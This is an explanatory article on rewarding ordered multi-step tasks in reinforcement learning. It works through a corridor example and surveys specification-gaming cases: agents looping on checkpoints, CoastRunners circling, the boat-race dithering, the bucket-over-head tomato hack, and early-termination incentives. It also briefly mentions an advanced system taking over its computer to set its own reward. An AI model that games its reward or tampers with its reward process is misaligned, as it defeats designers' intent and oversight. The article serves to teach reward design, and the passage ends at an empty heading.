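# Rewarding tasks that must be done in order, without paying for the same step twice

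## What is a sequential task, and how is an agent rewarded for one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and video games, steer robots and, more recently, write code. The designer decides what earns reward rather than specifying the right action for every situation, so the agent can learn the wrong behaviour if the reward is badly chosen.

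That decision gets harder when a task has several steps and their order matters. If only the finished task earns a reward, an untrained agent may make thousands of attempts without earning anything. Rewarding the steps along the way gives the agent more to learn from, but the agent may also find a way to collect the reward for one step repeatedly and never finish. Researchers who design rewards for such tasks try to keep the guidance while preventing repeated credit, meaning reward that an agent collects more than once for a step the designer meant to reward once.

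### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the square a robot is standing on. At each step the agent observes the state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives the probability of each action in every state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to a terminal state, after which the next attempt starts afresh.

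Training pushes the agent towards the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards shrunk:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the first step, r₂ the reward on the second, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after the first adds about 0.35 to the return. Discounting makes an agent prefer getting the same reward sooner. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite in an episode that never ends.

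Q-learning, an early and simple algorithm, shows how rewards turn into behaviour. It keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the return that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. After every step it moves that estimate a little towards

r + γ · max q(s′, a′),

which is the reward that has just arrived plus the discounted estimate for the best action a′ in the next state s′. Suppose all the estimates start at zero. Until the agent meets its first reward, every update moves a zero towards a zero, and nothing changes. Once a reward does arrive, the estimate for the action just before it rises, then on later visits the estimate for the action before that, and so on back towards the start.

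### Steps that count only after other steps

A task is sequential when some of its steps count only after others. A popular test of this kind comes from Minecraft, the block-building video game. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), the agent starts with an empty inventory in a randomly generated world and must craft an iron pickaxe. To do so, it must first chop logs, turn them into planks, make a crafting table and sticks, make a wooden pickaxe, mine cobblestone with it, make a stone pickaxe and a furnace, mine iron ore and smelt the ore into ingots. In a harder version, ObtainDiamond, the agent must go on to get a diamond. Under the rules in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020), it has 18,000 frames, or 15 minutes of play, to complete ObtainDiamond.

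Minecraft's rules enforce the order of the steps. An agent cannot get the cobblestone for a stone pickaxe without a wooden pickaxe, so the reward does not have to specify the order.

Other tasks have an order only because the designer wants one. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a small office laid out as a grid, where the agent should fetch coffee and bring it to a particular room. The agent can enter that room at any time, but it earns a reward of 1 only if it has already picked up the coffee and has not stepped on any decorations along the way. If the state records only the agent's position, the same step into the room can earn 1 on one occasion and 0 on another, with nothing in the state to distinguish the two cases.

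A Markovian reward r(s, a, s′) depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, while a non-Markovian reward also depends on what happened earlier in the episode. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) defines this formally by making one change to the Markov decision process, which is that the reward function takes the whole sequence of states so far as its input. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) still uses nearly the same definition, describing non-Markovian reward functions as those that map state histories to rewards.

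*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for coffee earlier and the robot has not yet served it. The first condition enforces order, and the second prevents repeated credit, because without it the robot could earn rewards for a second and a third cup after a single request. Both conditions refer to the past, so the reward is non-Markovian if the state shows only current requests and deliveries. If the state also recorded that a request was still open, the same reward would be Markovian. Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on the choice of state, and a designer can sometimes make a non-Markovian reward Markovian by changing the state.

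*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) describes such rewards as arguably the norm in practice, partly because people naturally describe tasks as a series of milestones, each with its own reward. Nobody seems to have counted how common they are, but the claim fits most everyday jobs one can think of.

Markovian rewards also have a theoretical limit. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markovian reward can convey some of the tasks a designer may have in mind. One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, which makes four possible policies. The designer accepts three of them and rejects only the policy that takes the second action in both states. For a Markovian reward to make the three accepted policies equally good, both actions would have to be equally good in each state, but then the rejected policy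 would be just as good as the others. If the accepted policies may differ in return, so long as each beats the rejected one, a slightly smaller reward for the second action in both states is enough. How much the limit matters therefore depends on how strictly the designer wants the agent to treat the acceptable policies as equal.

### Why designers pay before the end

The simplest reward for a sequential task is given once, when the whole task is complete. This is called a sparse reward, and it gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. The agent must first complete the whole sequence by chance, which becomes exceedingly unlikely in long tasks, according to *DISCOVER* (2025). *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the agent as wandering without any signal until then.

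So designers add rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. The intermediate events or places that earn them are called checkpoints. In the iron pickaxe task, twelve kinds of event earn a reward, including 1 for mining a log, 8 for a wooden pickaxe, 20 for a stone pickaxe, 10 for smelting an ingot and 30 for the iron pickaxe. Each kind earns a reward only for its first few occurrences (four logs, three ingots, one furnace), and a complete run earns 140. The iron pickaxe accounts for only 30 of that, so an agent that never makes one can still earn most of the reward. The limit on occurrences also makes the reward depend on what the agent has already done, because crafting uses up logs and the inventory does not always show how many the agent has mined.

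*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) gives evidence that the extra rewards help. In its grid world, a team of agents has to get past laser beams to reach the exits. An agent can block a beam of its own colour to let the others through, but a beam of another colour kills it. The original game gives no reward for crossing a laser. On a map with two lasers, the researchers added a shared reward for the first time each agent crossed each laser in an episode. Over 30 training runs with different random seeds, teams with the added reward learned a good policy significantly faster.

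They then delayed the reward by one to four steps after the crossing. Longer delays produced worse policies, even though the number of rewards stayed the same. This suggests that an agent learns most from a reward that arrives right after the step that earned it. On a related map with three lasers, MASER and HAVEN, two methods designed to discover subgoals on their own, did no better than a standard algorithm and succeeded only when the crossings were rewarded. These are small, artificial environments, and the delay experiment used only one learning algorithm, so the size of the effect may not carry over elsewhere.

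More reward is not always better, though, because what matters is whether the agent can avoid the rewarded steps. In another test, Molinghen and Lenaerts took a small world with 101 possible transitions between states, three of which led to the goal and earned a reward. When they removed up to four unrewarded transitions, the share of transitions that earned a reward rose, but an agent moving at random reached the goal less often.

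Even well-placed rewards can be far apart or encourage actions that make the next reward harder to get. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) rewarded an agent for every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, but human players often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making the iron pickaxe. Right after making a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to earn the reward for cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but the agent needs that table to make its next item, the stone pickaxe.

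Part of the trouble is that reward serves two purposes. Abel and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, distinguish reward that defines the task from reward that lays "bread crumbs" to help the agent learn it. The designer knows which is which, but the agent learns to increase the return, which adds both into one number. If the reward for learning steps adds up to more than the reward for the task, the agent will pursue those steps instead. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes this in a boat-racing game, where the agent circled to hit the same green blocks over and over.

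### A corridor with three checkpoints

We can check all of this by hand in a small example. A corridor has eight cells, numbered 0 to 7. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right on each step; moving left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Checkpoint A is in cell 1, B is in cell 4 and C is in cell 7. Entering C ends the episode. The designer wants the agent to visit A, then B, then C in as few steps as possible.

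The agent gets a reward of 1 each time it enters a checkpoint and 0 on every other step. The return weights the reward on step t by γ^(t − 1), so a reward on the first step counts in full. This reward is Markovian because it depends only on the cell the agent leaves and the cell it enters. As in Minecraft, the layout enforces part of the order, because an agent can't reach B for the first time without having passed through A.

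The intended run is seven moves to the right. At γ = 0.9 it goes like this:

| Step | Cell entered | Reward | Weight | Added to the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (A) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 (B) | 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.656 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.590 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 (C) | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

The return is 1 + 0.729 + 0.531 = 2.26. If another way of moving through the corridor earns more, the designer can change which events earn reward, what the system remembers about earlier steps, or what the agent can see.

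## Why does paying for every checkpoint visit make an agent loop?

Another way of moving does earn more, and it never leaves the first two cells. The agent steps right from cell 0 into A and earns 1. It steps back to cell 0, which earns nothing, then into A again for another 1, and carries on like that. The rewards arrive on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the return is

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = 1/(1 − γ²).

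At γ = 0.9 this comes to 1/0.19, or 5.26, which is more than twice the 2.26 that the agent earns by finishing.

Without discounting, the looping agent's total reward would grow forever, so suppose instead that every episode stops after 100 steps. The looping agent enters A on every odd-numbered step and collects 50, while the intended run still collects 3. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the looping agent would collect 500 and the intended run would still collect 3.

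Changing the discount factor doesn't stop the looping. The intended run earns rewards on steps 1, 4 and 7 and then stops. The loop earns its first three rewards on steps 1, 3 and 5, and then keeps earning. Since each of those three comes no later than its match in the intended run, the loop has the higher discounted return for any γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5 it earns 1.33 against 1.14. At γ = 0.99 the gap widens to 50.3 against 2.91, because a higher γ gives more weight to the loop's endless later rewards.

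### Why the loop settles on the first checkpoint

The agent could also loop on B. It would collect the reward at A on step 1 and the reward at B on steps 4, 6, 8 and so on, for a return of 4.84 at γ = 0.9. That is better than finishing but worse than looping on A. After entering A, the agent needs two steps to get back to it and three to reach B, so going on to B delays every later reward by one step.

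No strategy in this corridor earns more than the loop on A. No two checkpoints are next to each other, so the agent can earn at most one reward in any two consecutive steps, and the loop on A earns at that rate from the first step. With no discounting and a limit of 100 steps, the loop on B also earns 50. It starts earning one step later, but this loses no reward because the loop on A earns nothing on step 100. Any discounting makes the loop on A better than the loop on B.

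The return from looping depends on the distance between A and B. If B were in cell 2, right beside A, the agent could shuttle between the two and earn 1 on every step, for a return of 10 at γ = 0.9, and it would still never go to C.

The incentive to loop also doesn't weaken as the agent nears the end. The table gives the return from several cells at γ = 0.9, with the reward for the agent's next step undiscounted.

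| Agent is in cell | Return from going straight to C | Return from the best loop | Where it loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.26 | 5.26 | A |
| 1 (A) | 1.40 | 4.74 | A |
| 4 (B) | 0.81 | 4.74 | B |
| 6 | 1.00 | 4.74 | B |

In cell 6 the agent is one step from completing the task, but it earns almost five times as much by turning round and walking back to B. Entering C ends the episode, so an agent that finishes gives up all the rewards it could have collected by carrying on.

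The agent learns the loop early in training. An agent that moves left or right at random reaches A after 2 steps on average, B after 20 and C after 56, and it enters A six times on average before it first sees B. Suppose a Q-learning agent happens to step into A, back, in, back and in again, and each update completely replaces the old estimate. Its estimate for stepping right from cell 0 goes from 0 to 1, then to 1.81, then to 2.47. After five steps, the estimate already exceeds the 2.26 that the whole intended run is worth, and the agent has never been past cell 1. In real implementations the estimates change more slowly, but they approach the same value of 5.26.

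### A fault in the reward, not in the learning

The agent is working correctly when it loops, because its job is to maximise expected return and looping does that in the corridor. The reward is Markovian, so the first step from cell 0 into A and the tenth must both earn 1. The designer meant to reward only the first visit to A, but the rule doesn't depend on past visits.

Krakovna and colleagues also attribute this whole family of failures to a misspecified task rather than to any flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that whether such behaviour counts as a failure depends on what the researcher is doing. Someone testing a learning algorithm can be pleased that it found the loop, while someone who wanted the agent to walk the corridor can't. They also argue that a stronger algorithm may do worse by the designer's standard, since it can find an intricate way to exploit a small mistake that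 a weaker one would miss. The corridor loop, though, is simple enough that almost any algorithm that learns at all would find it.

More training won't remove the problem either. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) contrasts a faulty reward with the ordinary difficulties an agent faces, such as a change in its surroundings. An agent earns more by getting better at handling those difficulties, so training pushes it to improve, but nothing in training pushes it to correct a faulty reward.

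### The bicycle and the soccer robot

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a bicycle balanced and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

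This example has no checkpoints, but the agent loops for the same reason. It earns reward on the half of each circle that brings the bicycle closer to the goal and loses nothing on the half that takes the bicycle away. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent earned 1 for every metre it moved closer to the goal. Riding in a circle with a radius of 20 metres would then earn 40 per lap. If the goal were 1,000 metres away, riding straight there would earn 1,000, and the circling agent would match that after 25 laps, or a little over 3 kilometres.

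Under the same assumption, this loop earns about 0.32 per metre ridden, compared with 1 for the straight ride to the goal, so it earns more overall only if the episode is long enough and discounting is light enough. The corridor loop earns more than going to the goal under any discount factor, because its rewards come faster and never end.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides by Klassen (2016), reduces the bicycle example to a row of states leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to each forward step short of the goal, so those steps now give 2, while backward steps still give −1. A step forward and a step back therefore give a total of 1. The agent can collect the 100 only once but can repeat this pair of steps any number of times, so without discounting or a time limit,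 looping eventually earns more than reaching the goal.

In Klassen's version, a designer can test a reward scheme by adding up the rewards along any sequence of steps that brings the agent back to where it started. If the total is positive, the agent can gain more reward by repeating the sequence. Whether repeating it earns more than finishing the task depends on the discount factor, the time limit and the size of the other rewards.

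*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes the same failure in a soccer-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as it could. This loop is very short, since the robot only had to lose contact for a moment and then touch the ball again.

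Ng and colleagues trace well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the added rewards. They propose potential-based shaping, in which an agent that moves away from the goal loses the reward it gained by approaching.

### The CoastRunners boat

The best-known case is an agent that kept steering a boat in circles to hit the same targets. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training it on the game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course.

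The researchers put the game into an internal benchmark for learning systems, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. This was reasonable, because a player who is trying to win usually hits targets while getting round the course. But that is only true of a player who is racing, and the agent had no reason to race.

The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle and timed its movements to hit each target just as it reappeared. Even though the agent repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than any player could by completing the course in the normal way.

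A corridor checkpoint gives its reward again as soon as the agent steps off and back on, but a target in the CoastRunners lagoon has to reappear first. That delay limits how fast the agent can collect rewards from any one target, which probably explains why it circled among three instead of staying next to one. The delay was too short to make finishing the race the better choice. If the targets had never reappeared, the agent could have collected only three rewards in the lagoon per race.

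Krakovna and colleagues call the targets in CoastRunners a badly designed shaping reward. The term fits only loosely, because the targets replaced a reward for finishing rather than adding to one. Either arrangement can produce the same loop.

OpenAI proposed several ways to avoid the problem without writing a better score. One was to have the agent imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the course. Another was to have people rate whole attempts, which OpenAI thought might have stopped the circling with very little feedback. The post reports no test of either idea on this game. It also covers only one game, so the 20 percent shows how well a loop can score in an ordinary commercial game, but not how often that happens.

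### A boat race small enough to check

Leike and colleagues turned the CoastRunners problem into a test that anyone can run. Their boat race is one of a set of small grid environments, each built to show one safety problem. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) prints the full map, a five-by-five board with walls around the edge and one in the middle. The remaining eight cells form a ring, in which four cells with clockwise arrows alternate with four plain cells.

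The agent gets a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow, and it loses 1 on every step. An episode lasts 100 steps. The designers want the agent to sail round the ring as fast as possible. They measure this with the performance function, a score the agent never sees, which is the agent's clockwise movement minus its counter-clockwise movement.

The agent starts in a corner, next to an arrow. A full lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. Stepping onto one arrow and back off takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1, so doing this four times also takes eight steps and earns 4. Over a whole episode, both ways of moving enter an arrow 50 times and earn 150 − 100 = 50. But lapping the ring gets the highest possible hidden score, while stepping back and forth gets zero.

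So the loop in this environment earns exactly the same reward as the intended behaviour, whereas in the corridor it earns more. Even discounting doesn't separate the two, because the rewards arrive on the same steps either way, so the agent has no reason to prefer racing or looping.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms on it: A2C, which adjusts the agent's policy directly, and Rainbow, a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network. They trained each for a million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C in particular was unstable. Both algorithms learned to earn a high reward, but they moved back and forth on the arrows instead of completing the race.

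Leike and colleagues don't isolate why both agents end up dithering when lapping earns just as much reward, but a plausible cause is that dithering is a shorter loop. An agent has to learn the right move in eight cells to lap the ring but in only two to dither, and once those two moves earn a steady reward, there is nothing better to find. If that is right, agents will tend to settle on the shorter of two equally rewarded loops, so a designer can't treat equal rewards as safe.

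The result is easy to reproduce. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) needed ten well-behaved boat-race agents to start a different experiment. It trained them on the hidden score, because an agent trained on the visible reward finds the back-and-forth exploit by itself. The training used PPO and episodes of up to 200 steps, so the behaviour isn't limited to the two algorithms from 2017. Other researchers have since given the same environments to language models, as in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026).

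Leike and colleagues raise the objection that the test is unfair because it judges the agent by a score it can't observe. The agent has no way to know that stepping back and forth is not an equally valid way to earn the reward. The researchers kept the test that way on purpose, because designers in the real world often have an aim that the reward expresses only in part. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about the quality of A2C or Rainbow, but they do show that two capable algorithms will loop when looping earns the reward.

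### Loops are not tampering

In the corridor, the agent earns its reward under the rule the designer wrote, which gives 1 for entering A, and it really does enter A each time it collects the reward. This failure therefore differs from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. Krakovna and colleagues give the extreme example of a very advanced system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value.

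In another grid environment from Leike and colleagues, the agent has to water tomato plants and earns a reward for every plant that looks watered. Each plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out on each step. If the agent walks into the cell that holds a bucket, the bucket ends up over its head, and every plant then looks watered to it. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. The reward in that case rests on a false observation, whereas the boat really does enter each arrow in the right direction.

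The two problems need different fixes. Even if a designer secured the reward code and made every sensor perfect, the boat would still step back and forth, because neither caused the looping. Changing which entries earn a reward would stop the boat's looping but would not fix the bucket problem.

Not every badly written reward produces a loop. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. As in the corridor, the agent earned the reward as the designer wrote it, but here the mistake was in the description of the finished task. Rewarding the flip only once would not have helped, because the designer didn't want to reward it at all, whereas the corridor's designer does want to reward reaching A, exactly once.

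## Can a finishing bonus, a step cost or a single final reward stop the loop?

A designer can try to stop an agent from looping by keeping the checkpoint rewards and adding a bonus for finishing or a penalty for each step, or by replacing the checkpoint rewards with a single reward at the end. Each change can stop the loop in the corridor, but the bonus and the penalty work only at settings a designer would be unlikely to guess, and the single final reward removes the guidance that the checkpoints provided.

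### A bonus for finishing

Suppose entering C earns a bonus b on top of its usual reward of 1. The intended run reaches C on step 7, where rewards have a weight of 0.531, so its return at γ = 0.9 becomes 2.26 + 0.531·b. The loop on A still earns 5.26. Finishing has the higher return only if b is more than about 5.65, which makes the total reward for C over six times the reward for A or B.

The bonus needed grows quickly with the discount factor:

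| γ | Return from the loop on A | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 5.65 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 500 |

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) equates γ = 0.99 with an effective horizon of about 100 steps. An agent in the loop collects one reward every two steps, or about 50 over that horizon, and the finishing bonus has to make up for all of them. A higher γ lengthens the horizon and so requires a larger bonus.

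A bonus that is slightly too small can appear to work if the designer tests only the last part of the corridor. With b = 5 and γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at B does better by finishing, but one that starts in cell 0 still does better by looping on A.

Without discounting, no finishing bonus makes an agent finish promptly if it can tell how much time is left. Suppose episodes last 100 steps and the bonus is 10. Going straight to C earns 13 and looping to the end earns 50, but looping until step 93 and then walking to C, arriving on step 99, earns 59. This plan beats going straight to C however large the bonus is, because both plans collect it. An agent that can't tell how much time is left, and always makes the same move in the same cell, must either loop to the end or go straight to C, and it finishes only if the bonus is above 47.

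The agent also has to find the bonus before the bonus can affect its behavior, and it usually learns to loop long before that. Suppose it is looping on B and moves at random one time in ten. Each time it stands in cell 5, it has to go right twice against its own estimates to reach C, which happens about once in 400 tries. Every extra cell between B and C would make this about twenty times rarer. Once the agent has found C, with a bonus of 51 at γ = 0.99, A and B contribute less than 4 percent of the return from finishing, so the checkpoint rewards have little effect on what the agent does next.

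Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, give an example with a reward of 10 for the goal and 100 for a checkpoint that the agent can re-enter repeatedly. At γ = 0.9, the best policy stays at the checkpoint forever. They also trained an agent on a small Pacman game, with a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing. When the agent also earned 1 for every step it survived, it won only 12.9 percent of games after 2,500 training episodes, because it concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating. With a reward of 1 for each food pellet and none for surviving, it won 98.4 percent. Pacman can eat each pellet only once, so the agent can't be rewarded twice for the same pellet.

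### A cost for every step

The designer could instead subtract a step cost c from the reward at every step. At γ = 0.9, the looping agent incurs this cost forever, which lowers its return by 10c. The intended run incurs it seven times, which lowers its return by 5.22c. Finishing gives a higher return than looping once c is more than about 0.628.

Unlike the required bonus, the step cost needed to stop the loop doesn't grow as γ increases. At γ = 0.99 it is about 0.508, close to the loop's average reward of 0.5 per step. But a cost high enough to stop the loop also makes the intended run unattractive. At c = 0.628, its return is about −1.01.

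In the corridor as described, that doesn't matter, because entering C is the only way to end the episode. But if cell 0 also has a door that ends the episode after one step and earns nothing, leaving through it gives a return of −0.63, so the agent leaves immediately. No step cost makes finishing the best choice, because the agent does best by looping when the cost is below about 0.585 and by leaving when it is above that.

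*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias and traces it to the reward of zero that an agent implicitly gets after an episode ends. If every step earns a negative reward, zero is an improvement. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic environments, isolates the effect with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out or move to the third, which ends the episode. It should leave at once if every step earns −1 and stay if every step earns +1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) concludes from theory that an idealised general-purpose agent also seeks its own termination when rewards are negative and avoids it when they are positive.

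Early endings can also weaken penalties that have nothing to do with time. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a training method in which breaking a safety constraint raises the probability that the episode ends, and the reward shrinks in proportion. If that probability is one half, a penalty of 2 for excessive motor power counts as only 1. The robot then gains whatever the violation achieved and also receives a smaller penalty. The paper makes every reward term non-negative, so that ending early never avoids a penalty. That removes the incentive to end the episode, but the corridor's rewards were already non-negative, which is why looping there increases the total reward.

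*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports what may be a case of an agent ending episodes early to avoid step penalties. A simulated robot arm has to reach a target without hitting two pillars. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and an agent trained without the reward term for keeping clear of the pillars ended up colliding every time. The researchers then let episodes continue after a collision. In the final settings, each step carries a penalty of 0.05 plus the distance to the target, and each step inside a pillar carries a penalty of 0.2. If similar values applied in the preliminary runs, an agent that had not yet learned to reach the target would have lost less reward by crashing than by carrying on. The paper doesn't give this explanation. A simpler one is that the agent couldn't see the pillars, and at least one of them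 stood on the straight line to every target.

Even without an exit, an agent facing high penalties may avoid the task. *Trajectory First* (2025) raised the collision penalties in a button-pressing task, and an existing method then learned policies that never touched the button. *RLVP* (2026), which combines penalties for intermediate steps with a reward for the outcome, calls this the inaction trap. In its experiments, removing the outcome reward while keeping the penalties reduced success to zero in every training run.

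### One reward at the end

If only C earns a reward, the intended run has a return of 0.531 and every loop has a return of zero. This removes the incentive to loop at any discount factor, but the agent must still reach C by chance first.

How hard it is to reach the final reward by chance depends on what happens after a mistake. In the corridor, a random agent needs only 56 steps on average to reach C, because a wrong move sets it back by one cell. If every wrong move sent it back to cell 0, it would need seven correct moves in a row, which takes 254 steps on average. With C in cell 20, the averages would be 420 steps if a mistake set it back one cell and about 2.1 million if it sent the agent back to cell 0. Having more actions to choose from makes success even less likely. If a task needs ten correct actions in a row and the agent chooses among four each time, a random attempt succeeds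 about once in a million.

In the Pacman experiment, which used a small game, a single final reward slowed learning but did not prevent it. After 1,000 episodes, the agent with no reward for food won 0.6 percent of games, against 78.0 percent for the agent that earned 1 per pellet. By 2,500 episodes, they won 96.0 and 98.4 percent, respectively.

On harder tasks, the agent may learn nothing. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. After 50 million training steps on each of 12 tabletop tasks, the agents had mastered the two easiest, pushing and pulling a cube, but succeeded at most 1 percent of the time on the other ten. On four tasks with a humanoid robot, their success rate was still zero after 10 million steps.

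A step cost can make this search easier when no checkpoint earns anything. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons about Q-learning with estimates that start at zero. With a reward only at the goal, the number of steps needed to learn can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a cost of 1 per step and no other reward, it grows only with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The likely reason is that every action the agent has tried now looks worse than the ones it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones. This scheme also removes the loop, but the agent would still do better to leave through the door in cell 0, since leaving costs 1 and finishing costs 5.22.

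### Staged rewards that stall

Designers of robot tasks often write a separate reward for each stage. As in the corridor, these rewards can fail because the agent stays at a stage it has already mastered.

In one of Lee and colleagues' humanoid tasks, the robot must walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. They report that a reward written by human experts gets the robot to the package but not to the delivery, with a success rate of 0.00, the same as with the single final reward. (They also write in a figure caption that the human reward completes the task, which contradicts that number.) Two systems that use a language model to write and revise the reward reached 1.00 and 0.95 with the same learning algorithm, so the robot could learn the task, though each system had the advantage of trying many rewards and keeping the best one.

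Lee and colleagues don't show why the human reward stalled. An, De Vincenti and colleagues (2025) examined a similar failure more closely in *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*. In a test where a robot had to move its gripper to four points in order, one baseline kept giving the maximum reward for every completed stage. It got stuck at the third stage for about 3,000 training iterations, because the large rewards for earlier stages hid the small first rewards of the fourth. A second version cut the reward for completed stages to a minimum. It didn't get past the first stage, because the agent got more reward by continuing with the stage it had mastered than by moving on to one that gave no reward at first.

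They then had a four-legged robot with an arm pick up a box, carry it to a target and put it down. The first baseline got the box to the target but never put it down, so its success rate was zero. Lowering the box is the opposite of the lifting the robot had just learned, and it earns nothing until the robot gets it right. After every episode, their own method multiplies the rewards for the stage where the episode ended, up to a cap, and shrinks the others, so the reward grows wherever the robot is stuck. With this method, the robot succeeded in 93.6 percent of 500 simulated trials. A rival method that trained a separate policy for each stage reached 91.2 percent, so adjusting the rewards is not the only way past the stall.

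### Shorter episodes

In the corridor, ending episodes sooner never stops the loop by itself, though it gives the agent less time to loop. The agent needs at least seven steps to finish, and in seven steps the loop on A earns four rewards while the intended run earns three.

Shortening episodes to seven steps reduces the bonus needed from 5.65 to 1.39 at γ = 0.9, and from 50.3 to 1.03 at γ = 0.99. But a randomly moving agent then reaches C only if it goes right seven times in a row, which happens in one episode out of 128, so finding C takes 896 steps on average instead of 56. The designer also has to know the length of the shortest solution, because a limit below that length makes the task impossible.

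A short limit can also make the agent misjudge an early action whose payoff arrives after the cutoff, as *Deep reinforcement learning for key distribution based on quantum repeaters* (2022) points out.

Ending an episode when the agent has clearly failed differs from imposing a time limit. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, ended the episode when a character fell. This kept the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground. A fallen character also earned no further reward, which discourages falling as long as staying upright earns something. If each step gave a net negative reward, the same rule would encourage falling.

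### When a patch is good enough

A finishing bonus is enough when the designer can work out the most that looping could earn and an untrained agent reaches the goal often enough to discover the bonus. Low discount factors and short episodes make the first condition easier to meet.

A step cost is safe when the agent can't reduce its total penalty by ending the episode without finishing the task, or when the total penalty is capped. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) gives a robot agent 1 for success and subtracts a penalty if it keeps checking its surroundings without acting. The penalty is at most 0.5, so a successful attempt always scores higher than a failed one. This works because failed attempts earn nothing, whereas a failed attempt in the corridor can earn 5.26.

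A step cost and a finishing bonus together can also make finishing the best option when neither does so alone. With the door in place, a step cost of 0.6 and a bonus of 1 give a return of −0.34 for finishing, −0.60 for leaving and −0.74 for looping at γ = 0.9, and finishing still has the highest return at γ = 0.99. But these values work only for this corridor. If B were next to A, the agent could earn a checkpoint reward on every step, and the same cost would no longer stop it from looping.

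A designer can test a reward before training by working out the return of a few typical runs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) treats a reward and a discount factor together as a ranking of possible runs, such as one that succeeds, one that stays idle and one that crashes, so the designer can check whether success ranks first. The check covers only the runs the designer thought of. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), a robot learning to inspect objects received 10 for success and −10 for failure, with a small step cost and a limit of 100 steps. It also received a reward for facing its target, and learned to collect that reward by standing still.

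A single final reward is the safest choice when random behaviour reaches the goal reasonably often, as it does in the corridor. Longer tasks need the intermediate rewards, and *Robometer* (2026) shows one way to make advancing worthwhile. Its robot receives a penalty of 2 per step in the first stage of a task and 1 per step in the second, so advancing always lowers the basic penalty. The system has to track which stage the robot has reached to apply the right penalty.

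## How does a record of progress prevent repeated payment?

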